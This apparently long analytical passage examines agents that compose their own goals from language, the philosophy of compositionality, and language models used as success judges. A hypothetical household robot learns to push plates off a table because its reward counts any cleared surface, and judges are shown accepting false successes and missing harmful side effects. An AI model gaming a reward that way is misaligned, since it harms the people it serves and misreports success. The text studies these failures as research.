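| Goal | HERAKLES | BOSS | FuN | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect wood (trained) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| collect 2 woods | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| collect 4 woods | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that understands the sentence perfectly should show some decline. If each piece of wood were a separate attempt with a 0.88 chance of success, the chance of getting four would be 0.60, close to what BOSS achieved. BOSS may therefore have interpreted "4" correctly and failed more often because it had more chances to fail. FuN and POAD did much worse than this calculation predicts, so the extra chances to fail can't fully explain their results.

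HERAKLES did better than the calculated 0.72 for four pieces. Presumably it fails in episodes where it can't find any wood, and once it has found one tree, getting the remaining pieces is easy.

It also handled new wording well. Its success rate was 0.92 for "acquire wood", the same as for "collect wood". For the new goal "make wood sword", it was 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the trained goal "make wood pickaxe", which needs the same preparation but a different last action. POAD, which uses a language model to choose every basic action, scored 0.75 on the pickaxe and 0 on the sword. Carta and colleagues write that the other systems fail to reuse skills in this way, but BOSS dropped only from 0.37 on the pickaxe to 0.33 on the sword.

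The language model had learned what "4" and "acquire" mean from ordinary text before it played the game. An agent that knew only its partner's descriptions could not have learned these meanings unless the partner used those words. The researchers also supplied the goals used in training and the tests for success. HERAKLES therefore shows that an agent can carry out a new combination correctly when something else checks the result, but not whether the agent could check the result itself.

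### Variety matters more than volume

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers on some combinations of two properties, such as shape and colour, and tested them on the rest. The classifiers did better on the new combinations when they were trained on a wider range of combinations, but not when they were only shown more images of the same ones.

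The researchers also explain why variety has this effect. With enough different combinations, the networks came to represent each image as a sum, with one part for each property:

u(red, cat) = u(red) + u(cat)

A learner with such a representation can work out an unseen combination from three seen ones. For example, it can get the representation of a blue door by adding those of a blue cat and a red door, then subtracting that of a red cat. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation has this form, seeing each colour and each shape in two combinations is enough for perfect generalization. Tinker's robots seem to have developed something similar, since by the end of training their representations of the verbs were arranged the same way for every colour.

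Large image models trained on huge collections of pictures did better than chance on these tests but were far from perfect. Even a collection of 400 million captioned images lacks many ordinary word pairs, such as "tiny seat".

Experiments on language suggest something similar, though the amount of training data seems to matter more in them. *-CFQ* (2020) enlarged a test in which models turn questions into database queries. More training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but those combinations remained difficult at every dataset size.

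In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied how many tasks the demonstrations covered. With four tasks, which together included every object, container and button, the robot succeeded at fewer than 1% of the other tasks. With eight it succeeded at 24%, and with 16 at 82%.

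Success on new tasks seemed to depend on which pairs the robot had seen in training, such as a particular object with a particular container. For a given number of training tasks, it did better on a new task if it had already seen more of that task's pairs. Wang and colleagues then chose 16 tasks that included every possible pair exactly once. Training on those gave 78.2% success on the remaining 48, almost the same as the 78.6% overall success from training on all 64.

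A follow-up experiment separated understanding from skill. The researchers took a robot trained on only four tasks, which succeeded at 0.4% of new ones, and gave it a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success on the tasks outside the original four rose to 54.7%, while a robot trained from scratch on the same amount of data did much worse. The first robot must already have known how to grasp, place and press. It hadn't known which of these skills an unfamiliar command called for. (After the demonstrations, of course, the tasks were no longer completely new to it.)

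Seeing the parts of a command separately is not enough if one part affects another. In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the command named only the second container, so the robot had to use the instruction about the second object to place the first correctly. It made fewer mistakes as training covered more pairs of first object and second container. A version that read only the part of the command relevant to the current step couldn't learn the rule however much it trained, because it never had the necessary information.

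### New sentences that ask for something familiar

Some successes at generalization may be much less impressive than they look. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply a series of operations, such as sorting or keeping only the vowels, to a string of letters. Different series can have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then doing nothing gives the same result as doing nothing and then sorting it.

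Transformers trained only on final answers did well on a new series of operations if training had included another series with the same effect. When the researchers removed all these equivalents, accuracy fell to nearly zero, even for series of two operations in the simplest dataset. Accuracy rose to about 80% as they put the equivalents back. The models had learned to recognize a familiar transformation when a new series produced it, but could not work out an unfamiliar one from its parts.

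Pruthi and colleagues therefore argue that a combination should count as new only if what it describes is new. By that standard, IMAGINE's test goal "grasp green dog" is hardly new, because it describes a familiar event. The sentence "was grasp red chameleon" is new, because it describes a condition that no other sentence in training describes. A good score on goals like "grasp green dog" is weak evidence that a learner would interpret sentences like "was grasp red chameleon" correctly.

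Transformers trained on the intermediate results as well as the final answer did far better than those trained only on final answers. They were almost perfect on new series of the same length, including those with entirely new effects. Both kinds of model did worse when an operation appeared in positions or next to neighbours that were rare in training.

IMAGINE's reward function resembles the weaker kind of model because its training examples give only a yes or no for the whole sentence. A partner who also said which object the sentence referred to, and what had changed about it, would be providing something like intermediate results. The finding suggests that this would help, but nobody has tested it in Playground.

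Pruthi and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model. They trained the language model Llama3-8B to predict the output of computer programs. It improved substantially on new programs if its training had included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly if not. Llama3-8B is small and old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest current models can write out their reasoning step by step, and the small transformers did well when they could do this.

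Language models still have trouble following long chains of events. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gave six models a starting grid, explicit rules and a list of events, and asked for the final grid. Accuracy fell sharply as the list grew, and models that were equally accurate on single events differed widely on longer lists. An imagined goal of three or four words avoids most of this problem, but one that joins several goals would not.

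The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026) still lists goals "assembled from familiar primitives in unfamiliar combinations" as an open challenge. It cites a 2025 result in which leading language models scored about 75% on a test with compositional constraints. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is probably out of date.

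### When an imagined goal is likely to be read correctly

An agent has a good chance of interpreting an imagined goal correctly if the descriptions it has received combine each word with many others and include most of the goal's word pairs. The agent can check both conditions against its own list of descriptions. For "grow green tree", for example, IMAGINE's descriptions pair "grow" with "green" and "green" with "tree", but never "grow" with "tree".

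The missing pair does little harm here, because "grow" and "tree" don't affect each other's meaning and the agent can keep its old test for growth. But adding "was" to "grasp" reverses what the agent should look for at the end of the episode. To interpret a pair like that correctly, the agent needs to have heard "was" change the meaning of several similar words.

Applied to some goals that an agent might compose, this gives the following predictions:

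| Imagined goal | Relevant experience | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| grasp red tree | Red things and trees in many sentences | Correct |
| grow green tree | Growing animals, grasping trees | Usually correct, but some copies of the agent may differ |
| grasp lamp right of cat | "Left of" and "right most" | Depends on the random seed |
| was grasp red cat | "Was" only with other kinds of action | Possibly reversed, so that the agent holds on to the cat |
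| pull red box while spinning | Pulling and spinning separately | Right box, wrong manner |

The agent can't tell on its own whether the combination is an exception. "Watch magenta pillar" had familiar words in familiar positions, like dozens of commands that followed the rule. Only feedback from someone who knew the real meaning could show the robot that this command didn't.

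## When swapping words preserves what people mean

The robots misread "watch magenta pillar" because they applied a good rule to one of two exceptions the experimenters had built in. Many exceptions occur naturally in ordinary language. Swapping one word for another preserves what people mean when each word contributes the same meaning whatever words surround it. "Grow" does this in Playground, but "cut", "open" and "clean" don't in English.

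### What compositionality guarantees

Philosophers and linguists discuss this under the name of compositionality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) formulates the principle, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine what the whole expression means. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, adds that everyone reads a tacit "that's all" into it, so nothing else plays a part. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality*, write the principle as an equation, which for a verb and its object comes to

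m(verb + object) = r(m(verb), m(object))

Here m gives the meaning of an expression, and r is the rule for combining a verb with an object.

The principle guarantees that r exists, but not that a learner can work it out from examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* describes an absurd version of French in which "le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, as usual, but "le chat aboie" means that the cat dances and "le chat pue" means that the skunk eats. This language still satisfies the equation, because r can be any pairing of inputs with outputs.

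The principle allows only swaps between synonyms. If "perspires" and "sweats" mean the same, so do "Sally perspires" and "Sally sweats". IMAGINE swaps "lion" for "lamp", which are not synonyms, so it needs a stronger assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Szabó's invented language Crypto-English, which is identical to English except that two sentences (and their synonyms) have traded meanings. In Crypto-English, "Elephants are grey" means that Julius Caesar was murdered on the ides of March, and the sentence about Caesar means that elephants are grey. If English satisfies the equation, so does Crypto-English. A learner who has heard neither sentence can't tell which of the two languages it is learning.

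IMAGINE is in much the same position with "grow any plant". Many possible languages agree on all 192 described goals but differ on this one. The designers' language is the simplest guess, so a classifier that favours simple rules will probably settle on it, but that preference comes from the classifier, not from the principle of compositionality. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that the principle concerns languages and doesn't specify what a speaker or a neural network must do to count as compositional.

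Word swapping assumes something close to what philosophers call systematicity. Anyone who understands "black dog" and "white cat" can presumably also understand "black cat" and "white dog". But the Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch" and "without an hour". Someone can also know what "natural disaster" and "wine selection" mean without knowing what "natural selection" is. By one linguist's estimate, English also has around 25,000 idioms, and people have to learn many of them one at a time.

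### Cutting grass and cutting cake

Idioms can be recognized as special cases, but the philosopher John Searle argued that literal uses of common verbs have the same problem. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, quotes his best-known example. Someone told to cut the grass has not obeyed if they stab it with a knife, and neither has someone told to cut the cake if they run over it with a lawnmower. Searle holds that "cut" is literal and has the same meaning in both orders, yet different actions count as carrying them out. His argument applies directly to goals because he tests meaning by asking what would count as obeying.

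Searle's explanation is that speakers rely on background assumptions about how people treat grass and cakes. In *Literal meaning* (Searle, 1978), he argued that the literal meaning of a sentence generally applies only against such a background. If the background changes, so does what counts as success. At a firm that sells strips of turf, an employee told to cut the grass should slice it up rather than mow it.

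One objection is that "cut" might be two words with the same spelling, like "bank", and an agent would then just have to learn both. Searle's test is to join two uses under one verb and see whether the sentence sounds wrong. The philosopher Beyer applies it to "open" in *Two kinds of knowledge about truth conditions* and finds nothing wrong with "Bill opened the hand and the door", although opening a hand and opening a door are different kinds of action. The sentence sounds a little strained, so the test isn't decisive. But if "open" had separate senses for doors, hands, jars, books and umbrellas, it would be hard to explain how people so easily understand the verb when it is used with a new object.

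The meaning of "cut" also depends partly on method, whereas a plant has grown however the growth came about. Suppose an agent has learned "cut" from lawns and hedges and has concluded that a thing has been cut when it is shorter than before. It would then count a cake run over by a lawnmower as cut, which is not what people mean by cutting a cake.

### Red watermelons and stone lions

An adjective's meaning can depend on its noun in the same way. *A contextualist challenge*, an earlier part of Beyer's essay, quotes the philosopher Lahav on what counts as red. Most of a red bird's surface must be naturally red, but a red table needs only a red top, which can be painted. A red apple is red on the outside, and a red watermelon is red on the inside. Each object in Playground has a single colour, so "red" means the same thing in every goal.

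Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, sets out the usual classification of adjectives by what follows from combining them with a noun:

| Class | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | carnivorous mammal | It is carnivorous, and it is a mammal |
| Subsective | skillful surgeon | She is a surgeon, but may not be skillful at anything else |
| Privative | counterfeit banknote | On the usual view, it is not a banknote |
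| Noncommittal | alleged murderer | He may or may not be a murderer |

With an intersective adjective, the phrase picks out whatever belongs to two sets at once:

‖red cat‖ = ‖red‖ ∩ ‖cat‖

Swapping the noun after "red" is safe because the set of red things stays the same. It isn't safe with "skillful", because a skillful surgeon who also plays the violin may play it badly. Partee treats "tall" as intersective, like "red", but dependent on context, since the height that counts as really tall for a snowman depends on whether a two-year-old or a group of students builds it. "Small" in gSCAN is similar because it depends on the other shapes in the scene.

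In "stone lion", the noun changes meaning. According to Partee, listeners normally interpret the noun first and then adjust the adjective to fit. But no ordinary lion is made of stone, so the phrase would then describe nothing. Listeners therefore broaden "lion" to include statues. An agent that knows "feed red lion" and "grasp stone lion" could compose "feed stone lion" without any sign that "lion" no longer refers to an animal.

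Partee thinks that "fake" and "counterfeit" work the same way, and that no adjective is really privative. People can sensibly ask "Is that gun real or fake?", which suggests that "gun" can include fake guns. She also cites evidence from Polish, where speakers can put some adjectives at one end of a sentence and their nouns at the other. The Polish word for "counterfeit" allows this, as ordinary adjectives like "large" do, but the word for "alleged" doesn't.

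### How defenders of compositionality reply

Most defenders of compositionality accept these examples but deny that they refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a refutation would need a phrase whose meaning changes while the meanings of its parts stay the same. Searle shows only that people do something different to cut grass than to cut cake. If "cut" contributes something different next to "grass" than next to "cake", the meaning of the whole still follows from the meanings of the parts on that occasion. Everyone already accepts this for "I", which refers to a different person depending on who says it.

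Some defenders extend the idea to words that nobody pronounces. At a children's party, "the dog spoon" could mean the spoon with a picture of a dog or the one a dog has licked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that the phrase really means "spoon that bears relation R to dogs", with the context supplying R. It adds that whether English contains such hidden elements is an empirical question, and that it might not.

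Other defenders explain the variation by giving words richer meanings. Partee's stretched nouns are one example. Del Pinal, in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, argues that a noun's meaning has one component that determines what the noun applies to and another that doesn't, and that phrases such as "fake gun" draw on the second. Bücking and Maienborn (2019), in *Coercion by modification*, describe a related theory, Pustejovsky's Generative Lexicon, in which an adjective can link to extra information stored with the noun. One could treat verbs similarly. If the entry for "cake" included the fact that people divide cakes into portions, "cut" could draw on it.

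The philosopher Emma Borg defends a thinner notion of meaning. She argues that anyone who knows the words in "John cut the sun" knows that it is true if John stands in the cutting relation to the sun. The sentence is false if nothing John does affects the sun, and true if he severs its mass. Beyer replies that someone who caused an explosion that broke the sun in two would not have cut it. This seems right, and it leaves Borg with cases where the sentence is clearly false but none where it is clearly true. An agent needs a clear case of achieving its goal in order to have something to practise towards.

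Word swapping would be no safer even if the defenders are right about English, as they may well be. They keep the equation true by letting m("cut") vary or by including more in m("cake"). An agent that has heard only about cut grass and grasped cakes hasn't learned how m("cut") varies or what else m("cake") includes.

If the meaning of "cut" varies only with the noun beside it, a partner who describes enough kinds of cutting can teach the pattern. IMAGINE's language encoder processes the whole sentence, so the agent could in principle learn a different test for each pair of words it hears about. But if the meaning also depends on the occasion, as with the dog spoon or the turf firm, the agent needs to know who is speaking and why. When the agent composes "grasp dog spoon" for itself, there is no speaker with a particular spoon in mind, so it can only prepare for the different things a person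 might later mean.

### Why "grow" is safe and "clean" isn't

Playground avoids all of this because a single test covers every goal that begins with "grow":

"grow X" is fulfilled if some object that is X is bigger at the end than at the start

The noun picks out the objects and the verb specifies the change, and neither alters the other's meaning. "Grasp" works the same way. So the designers had ensured that swapping words would preserve meaning before any agent began to learn. When IMAGINE correctly interprets "grow green tree", it shows that it can find a uniform rule where one exists, but this is little evidence of how it would handle verbs that have no such rule.

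Household verbs are less uniform:

| Goal | What a speaker would check |
|---|---|
| open the door | People can walk through the doorway |
| open the jar | The lid is off |
| open the book | The pages are visible |
| clean the plate | No food is left on it |
| clean the whiteboard | The writing has gone |
| clean the fish | The guts are out |

An agent that had learned "clean" from plates and whiteboards, if told to "clean the fish", would probably wash it, inspect its skin and record a success, even though the person usually wants it gutted. The additive representations that help image classifiers with new combinations wouldn't help here. A network that used them would estimate "clean the fish" by starting from "clean the plate", subtracting what it knows about plates and adding what it knows about fish, so its goal would still be a fish with nothing on its surface.

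### Three gaps between the sentence and the speaker

A recombined goal can fail to match what people mean in three different ways, and they call for different remedies.

**The sentence has no settled meaning.** Searle's examples include "Bill opened the grass" and "Bill opened the sun", which are grammatical and made of ordinary words. An agent in a kitchen could similarly replace "jar" with "parsley" and get "open the parsley". A cook would know to open the bag if the parsley were sealed in one, but if it is a loose bunch on a chopping board, there is no settled result to check for.

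Pagin and Westerståhl raise the possibility that a new sentence has no meaning until somebody uses it, and only seems to have one before then. They also note that speakers interpret new sentences alike far more often than chance would predict, as when people discuss a news broadcast. One could test this for a particular sentence by asking several people separately what would count as, say, opening the parsley. If their answers vary widely, the sentence has no settled meaning for the agent to get right, and IMAGINE would practise whatever its classifier happened to accept.

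Some sentences, such as "Grow any lamp", have a clear meaning but nobody can fulfil them. This is the least harmful gap, because an agent with an accurate classifier loses only time.

**The agent fulfils the words but violates something the speaker left unsaid.** In Searle's example, a customer orders a steak with fried potatoes without saying that it should come to his table rather than his house, or that it shouldn't be encased in concrete. Recanati agrees with Searle that a steak delivered in either of those ways wouldn't satisfy the order, even though the customer was speaking literally.

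Suppose a household robot with IMAGINE's heuristic has heard three descriptions, which it stores as the goals "clear the path", "sweep the path" and "sweep the table". The first two differ by one word, so the robot treats "clear" and "sweep" as interchangeable. It then changes "sweep the table" into "clear the table", an ordinary English request that it has never heard.

The robot's only examples of clearing come from the path, where it pushed leaves and fallen branches onto the lawn. Its reward function has learned, quite reasonably, that a surface is clear when nothing is left lying on it. The robot now practises on a table with six plates. It can carry them to the kitchen, which takes 200 steps, or push them over the edge, which takes 10. The reward function accepts both results. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, the two methods are worth

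carrying: 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

pushing: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The robot will learn to push things off the table. The owner would have to admit that the table is clear afterwards, but she wouldn't say that the robot had done what "clear the table" means in a dining room. The swap preserved the dictionary meaning of "clear" but lost the assumption that the things on a table are worth keeping, which the robot couldn't have learned from clearing leaves.

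Adding "without breaking anything" to the goal would save the plates, but the robot could then stack them on the floor or put them in the bin. Searle describes this regress, in which each assumption a speaker spells out depends on others. Feedback from the partner wouldn't necessarily help either. A partner who watched the plates fall might say "you break plate", and IMAGINE would add "break plate" to its goals.

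## Language models that compose the goals and judge success

The robot that pushes the plates off the table has no information about whether plates are worth keeping. Developers pretrain language models on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people carry plates to the kitchen and get upset when one breaks. An agent that uses such a model therefore starts with much of the knowledge of ordinary usage that IMAGINE had to learn from 192 described goals.

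Such an agent can also work without a social partner, since the language model can propose goals, describe what happened and judge the result. But even if the model interprets a goal correctly, it can misjudge whether the agent has achieved it, and it may propose goals that people wouldn't choose.

### How LMA3 works

LMA3, which Colas and colleagues built in 2023 as a successor to IMAGINE, gives all three jobs to ChatGPT. The agent plays CookingWorld, a text-based game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It reads descriptions of the kitchen and picks commands such as "slice potato", 25 per episode. Every episode starts from exactly the same kitchen. ChatGPT has a separate prompt for each of its roles, which are the generator, the relabeller and the reward function. An episode goes like this:

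1. The generator receives a record of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It composes a new goal and picks two to four goals from the list as steps towards it.
2. The agent carries out these subgoals in order. It remembers a sequence of actions for every goal it has reached, so it only has to replay the sequences one after another. A fifth of the time it cuts the last one short, and it fills any remaining steps with random actions, favouring rare ones.
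3. The relabeller reads the record of the episode and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. These can be quite different from the goal the agent was pursuing.
4. The reward function reads the same record and checks the main goal, the subgoals and the relabeller's descriptions. For each one it answers yes or no, and if yes, at which step.
5. The agent stores each new achievement together with the actions that led to it. If it already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps the shorter one.

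The generator starts after 4,000 episodes. Until then, the agent practises goals drawn at random from the relabeller's descriptions, which gives it simple skills to combine.

One composed goal was to assemble a meal of fried yellow potato and roasted red apple on a dining chair. The generator split this into frying the potato, cooking the apple in the oven and putting both on the chair. IMAGINE can't combine goals this way. Colas and colleagues point out that in this kitchen its word swaps would produce either nonsense, such as "open the parsley", or goals already on their own list of simple actions.

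LMA3 can also reject nonsense, which IMAGINE's classifier can't. The prompt for LMA3's reward function includes examples of goals to refuse, such as "cook an omelet", because the game has no omelets, and "achieved goal: do xx", because it makes no sense. The language model writes out these reasons, but the agent receives only a "no", just as it would for a goal it could reach with more practice.

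### What the agent learned

Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct descriptions of things it had done, but many of them describe the same skill in different words. The model might write "grab" in one episode and "pick up" in the next, or "cabinet" for "cupboard".

To see whether the agent had learned anything people would care about, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals, such as slicing an apple or opening the fridge, and did not show them to the agent. By the researchers' own tests, it learned to reach a large share of them. The team then searched its stored action sequences with a program that recognizes all 69 goals, and success rose to 98% without further practice. The agent had already done nearly all of these things, but the relabeller had sometimes described those episodes differently.

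A baseline agent trained directly on the 69 goals reached 100%, so LMA3 lost very little by finding its own goals. But the test measures skill more than interpretation. The researchers made almost all of the goals by pairing each action in the game with each object it applies to, so a goal such as "open the fridge" is practically a command the agent can issue.

The composed goals were less impressive, because they all asked for some kind of recipe and differed only in its ingredients or in properties such as being vegetarian or colourful. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the kitchen, which is reasonable because it allows little besides cooking. The language model may also have contributed, since some later models have made a narrower range of choices than people in the same tasks.

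Most of the variety in LMA3's goals came from the relabeller. Its prompt contains 11 example descriptions, which were simple in one version, like "roast a white onion", and more elaborate in another, like "open three containers" or "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". With the elaborate examples, the agent discovered more varied goals for the rest of its training, and more of them combined several actions. It also used category words such as "fruit" slightly more often. Adding the generator raised variety only slightly.

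A few sentences from a person can therefore influence thousands of goals, which takes far less work than describing episodes one by one. Mistakes in those sentences could also spread to many goals. One of the printed examples wrongly describes the player as having cut a potato by step 84. The player has only picked it up by then and cuts it at step 85. A model that copied this error would credit the agent with cutting a potato one action too early. The reward function's prompt gives the right step for the same episode, so the reward function might catch the mistake.

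### Tidying the kitchen and wasting food

LMA3's goals included "waste food" and tidying the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer. The game has no command for wasting or tidying, so these words came from the language model. A person would understand both goals, but probably wouldn't want to waste food.

"Waste food" has a clear enough meaning, since a speaker would say the agent had done it if it threw away something people could have eaten. The relabeller's prompt specifies the most "interesting, impressive, novel or creative" achievements and includes nothing about whether anybody would welcome them, so wasting food qualifies as easily as tidying up. ChatGPT could presumably have answered correctly if asked whether people like having their food wasted, but LMA3 doesn't include that question at any step.

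The tidying goal is welcome, but it sets a low standard because the full sentence requires only that the knife end up in the drawer. If the agent kept only "tidy up the kitchen", most people would also expect clear counters and closed cupboards, and perhaps more, depending on the household. The researchers' own example for the generator is similarly loose. It breaks "do the dishes" into picking up the plate, putting it in the sink and washing it, which is enough only if there is one plate.

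### How often the reward function is wrong

Colas and colleagues compared the reward function's outputs with human labels on 100 episodes. Humans labeled 56 episodes as successes and 44 as failures. The reward function classified 9% of the successes as failures and 9% of the failures as successes.

The second figure is imprecise because it comes from about four mistakes in 44 failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 22%.

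Even if 9% is exactly right, it isn't the share of the agent's recorded successes that are false. That share also depends on how often the agent really succeeds:

false share = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

Here p is the proportion of attempts that really succeed, f is the proportion of failures that the reward function accepts, and m is the proportion of successes it misses. With f and m both at 9%, a thousand attempts come out like this:

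| Real successes | Correctly recorded | Failures recorded as successes | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 455 | 45 | 9% |
| 100 | 91 | 81 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 91% |
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 100% |

The reward function is equally accurate in every row. The share of reported successes that are false grows because there are more failures to misjudge. Given the uncertainty about f, the 47% figure could be anywhere from about 20% to about 70%.

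A newly composed goal usually starts near the bottom of the table because the agent hasn't yet learned how to achieve it. Its rewards are therefore least reliable when the agent has few or no real successes to learn from. If the goal is impossible, every reward is false, and the agent can soon receive one. If mistakes in judging success were independent, an agent that failed ten times in a row would have a 61% chance of at least one false success.

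LMA3's recorded achievements are probably more reliable than this, because most of them come from the relabeller, which lists only what seems to have happened. Most of its descriptions should therefore be true before the reward function checks them. The lower rows apply mainly to goals composed in advance. The reward function's check on the relabeller is weakened because the same model does the relabelling and the checking. The survey by Tayal and colleagues reports that self-correction works less well when the critic tends to miss the same errors as the model it is checking.

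LMA3's rule of keeping the shorter sequence could make errors last. Suppose the agent knows a 12-action way of slicing and frying a potato, and the reward function then wrongly registers success after five actions. The agent would replace its working sequence with the five-action one, and a later real success could replace that only if it took fewer than five actions. Colas and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They used the same reward function to measure how well the agents mastered their own goals, so a repeated misjudgment would have counted as mastery.

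If the error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true success rate from the recorded one, q:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the table's second row, 172 of the 1,000 attempts are recorded as successes, and the formula gives (0.172 − 0.09) / 0.82 = 0.10, which is correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues for correcting the results of language-model judges in this way. The correction would help a researcher measure how well an agent is doing, but it is less useful to the agent, which has to distinguish the real successes among the 172 from the false ones. The formula also requires error rates measured on similar goals, and nobody has measured them for a goal the agent has just made up.

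### Newer judges and stricter thresholds

Researchers now often use language models to judge what other programs have done. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared such judges with experts who had reviewed the work of web agents, programs that carry out tasks on websites. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini called a run successful, it was right only 61% to 65% of the time, depending on what information it received.

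*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these runs, 32% of which had succeeded. The language models that wrote out their verdicts accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, but 77% to 89% of the runs they accepted had succeeded. Kev-4B, a small model that outputs a probability instead, accepted 88% of the successful runs, but only 65% of the runs it accepted had succeeded.

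Those figures imply that Kev-4B accepted about 22% of the failures. If it were equally accurate on a goal that an agent achieves one time in ten, 69% of the successes it recorded would be false. Stricter judges are probably better for training an agent, even though they miss more successes, because false rewards tend to do more damage than missing ones.

A designer can also make a given judge stricter. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, judged videos of a robot. When asked for a yes or no, it accepted too many failures. The researchers then counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false positives fell substantially.

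When an agent rarely achieves a goal, a stricter threshold for judging success can greatly reduce the share of recorded successes that are false. Suppose the stricter threshold cut the false positive rate from 9% to 1% but made the judge miss 40% of real successes. If the agent achieved the goal in one of every ten attempts, the judge would record 60 true successes and 9 false ones in a thousand attempts, so 13% of the recorded successes would be false instead of 47%.

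A stricter threshold doesn't help with harm that the judge fails to detect. The experts had also marked runs in which the web agent caused unintended side effects, and every judge in *To Jev or Not to Jev* had trouble detecting these. The language models that wrote out verdicts had F1 scores of 27% to 34%, and Kev-4B flagged no side effects at all at the usual threshold. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the exact scores don't mean much. Still, a judge of this kind might well accept the cleared table and miss the broken plates. A model trained on a great deal of text about what people value may still fail to check for those things when it judges whether a task is done.

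### Judging from pictures

LMA3's reward function judges success from a text log in which the game records what each action did. A robot's reward function has to judge success from images, and for an imagined goal it has to recognize a combination that the agent's designers may never have tested.

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) trained Flamingo, an early vision-language model, on human judgments of whether an agent had succeeded. In a simulated household and with a real robot, Flamingo handled unfamiliar instructions or changes in the scene better than reward models built for the purpose. It had more difficulty with videos that people had filmed of their own activities.

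Some agents use a judge that needs less computation, called a dual encoder. CLIP is the best-known example. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the sentence, and the reward depends on how similar the two lists are. According to Colas and colleagues, an agent that used a CLIP-based reward in Minecraft could get useful rewards for only a narrow range of short-term goals.

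Dual encoders have particular trouble with combinations. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that the best ones recognized a single coloured object very accurately but did far worse at matching colours to several objects. Training on captions with swapped words helped on tests that also used swapped words, but hardly at all on another test of the same ability. *CompoSET* (2026) compared captions that differed by exactly one edit and concluded that much of dual encoders' apparent progress came from how earlier tests were built.

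Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, separated two reasons why a model might misjudge a long caption. It might not recognize one of the parts, or it might recognize the part alone but not within the full caption. They broke each caption into simple statements, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and then made the same change, such as "sofa" to "chair", in both the statement and the full caption. If a model could tell the true statement from the false one but couldn't do the same with the full captions, it had trouble combining the parts.

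CLIP got 69.5% of the simple statements right on this test, where chance is 50%. A variant of CLIP trained to handle combinations improved from 81% to 87% on a standard benchmark. Gandhi and colleagues found that it had become better at recognizing single parts but lost more accuracy than CLIP when it had to combine them.

Vision-language models that generate text did much better on single statements, and their performance dropped less when statements were combined. Such a model judges success by answering whether the image shows what the sentence describes. But all 15 models tested had more trouble as captions became more complex, and the effect depended on the kind of word added. Adding relations made a model worse at judging relations, while adding colours had little effect on how well it judged them. This favours short imagined goals like "grow red cactus" over goals that place a cup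 left of a plate and behind a jar.

Navasardyan and colleagues read through some of the mistakes in their test of models that judge robots' success. The models mostly detected when a robot had picked up the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but mostly missed physical failures, such as a grasp slipping or the gripper closing on nothing. The researchers didn't count these cases systematically, but their scores are consistent with this pattern. On assembly tasks, where success depends on parts making contact, no model's balanced accuracy exceeded 0.60. In one recording, an apple fell before it reached the bowl, but the model's output described the apple as visible in the bowl.

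Several obvious remedies helped little. A majority vote among the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. Cropping the video to where the outcome would be visible raised the best model's score from 0.773 to 0.797. More reasoning didn't seem to help either, since one model's wrong verdicts came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

All five models that other teams had fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. One had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of its original test cases were failures, so it could have scored nearly as well by always answering "failure". On a balanced set of the same recordings, it almost always answered "failure".

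The best judge in this test was Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 model, and stronger models may do better. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 that was wrong equally often on successes and failures would accept 23% of failures. If a robot achieved a goal one time in ten, nearly three-quarters of the successes recorded by this judge would be false.

### The goals models choose

LMA3 used ChatGPT as a crude model of human interests. This assumed that if a language model interprets sentences much as people do, it would also pick the goals people would pick. Two studies have since compared models with people directly.

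Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 176 people and GPT-4o a list of ordinary objects and asked them to imagine being in a room with those objects and to invent tasks to pass the time. Each task needed a goal and a scoring system. The researchers gave the model each participant's answers to questionnaires about values and thinking style, to see whether it would invent the sort of tasks that person might.

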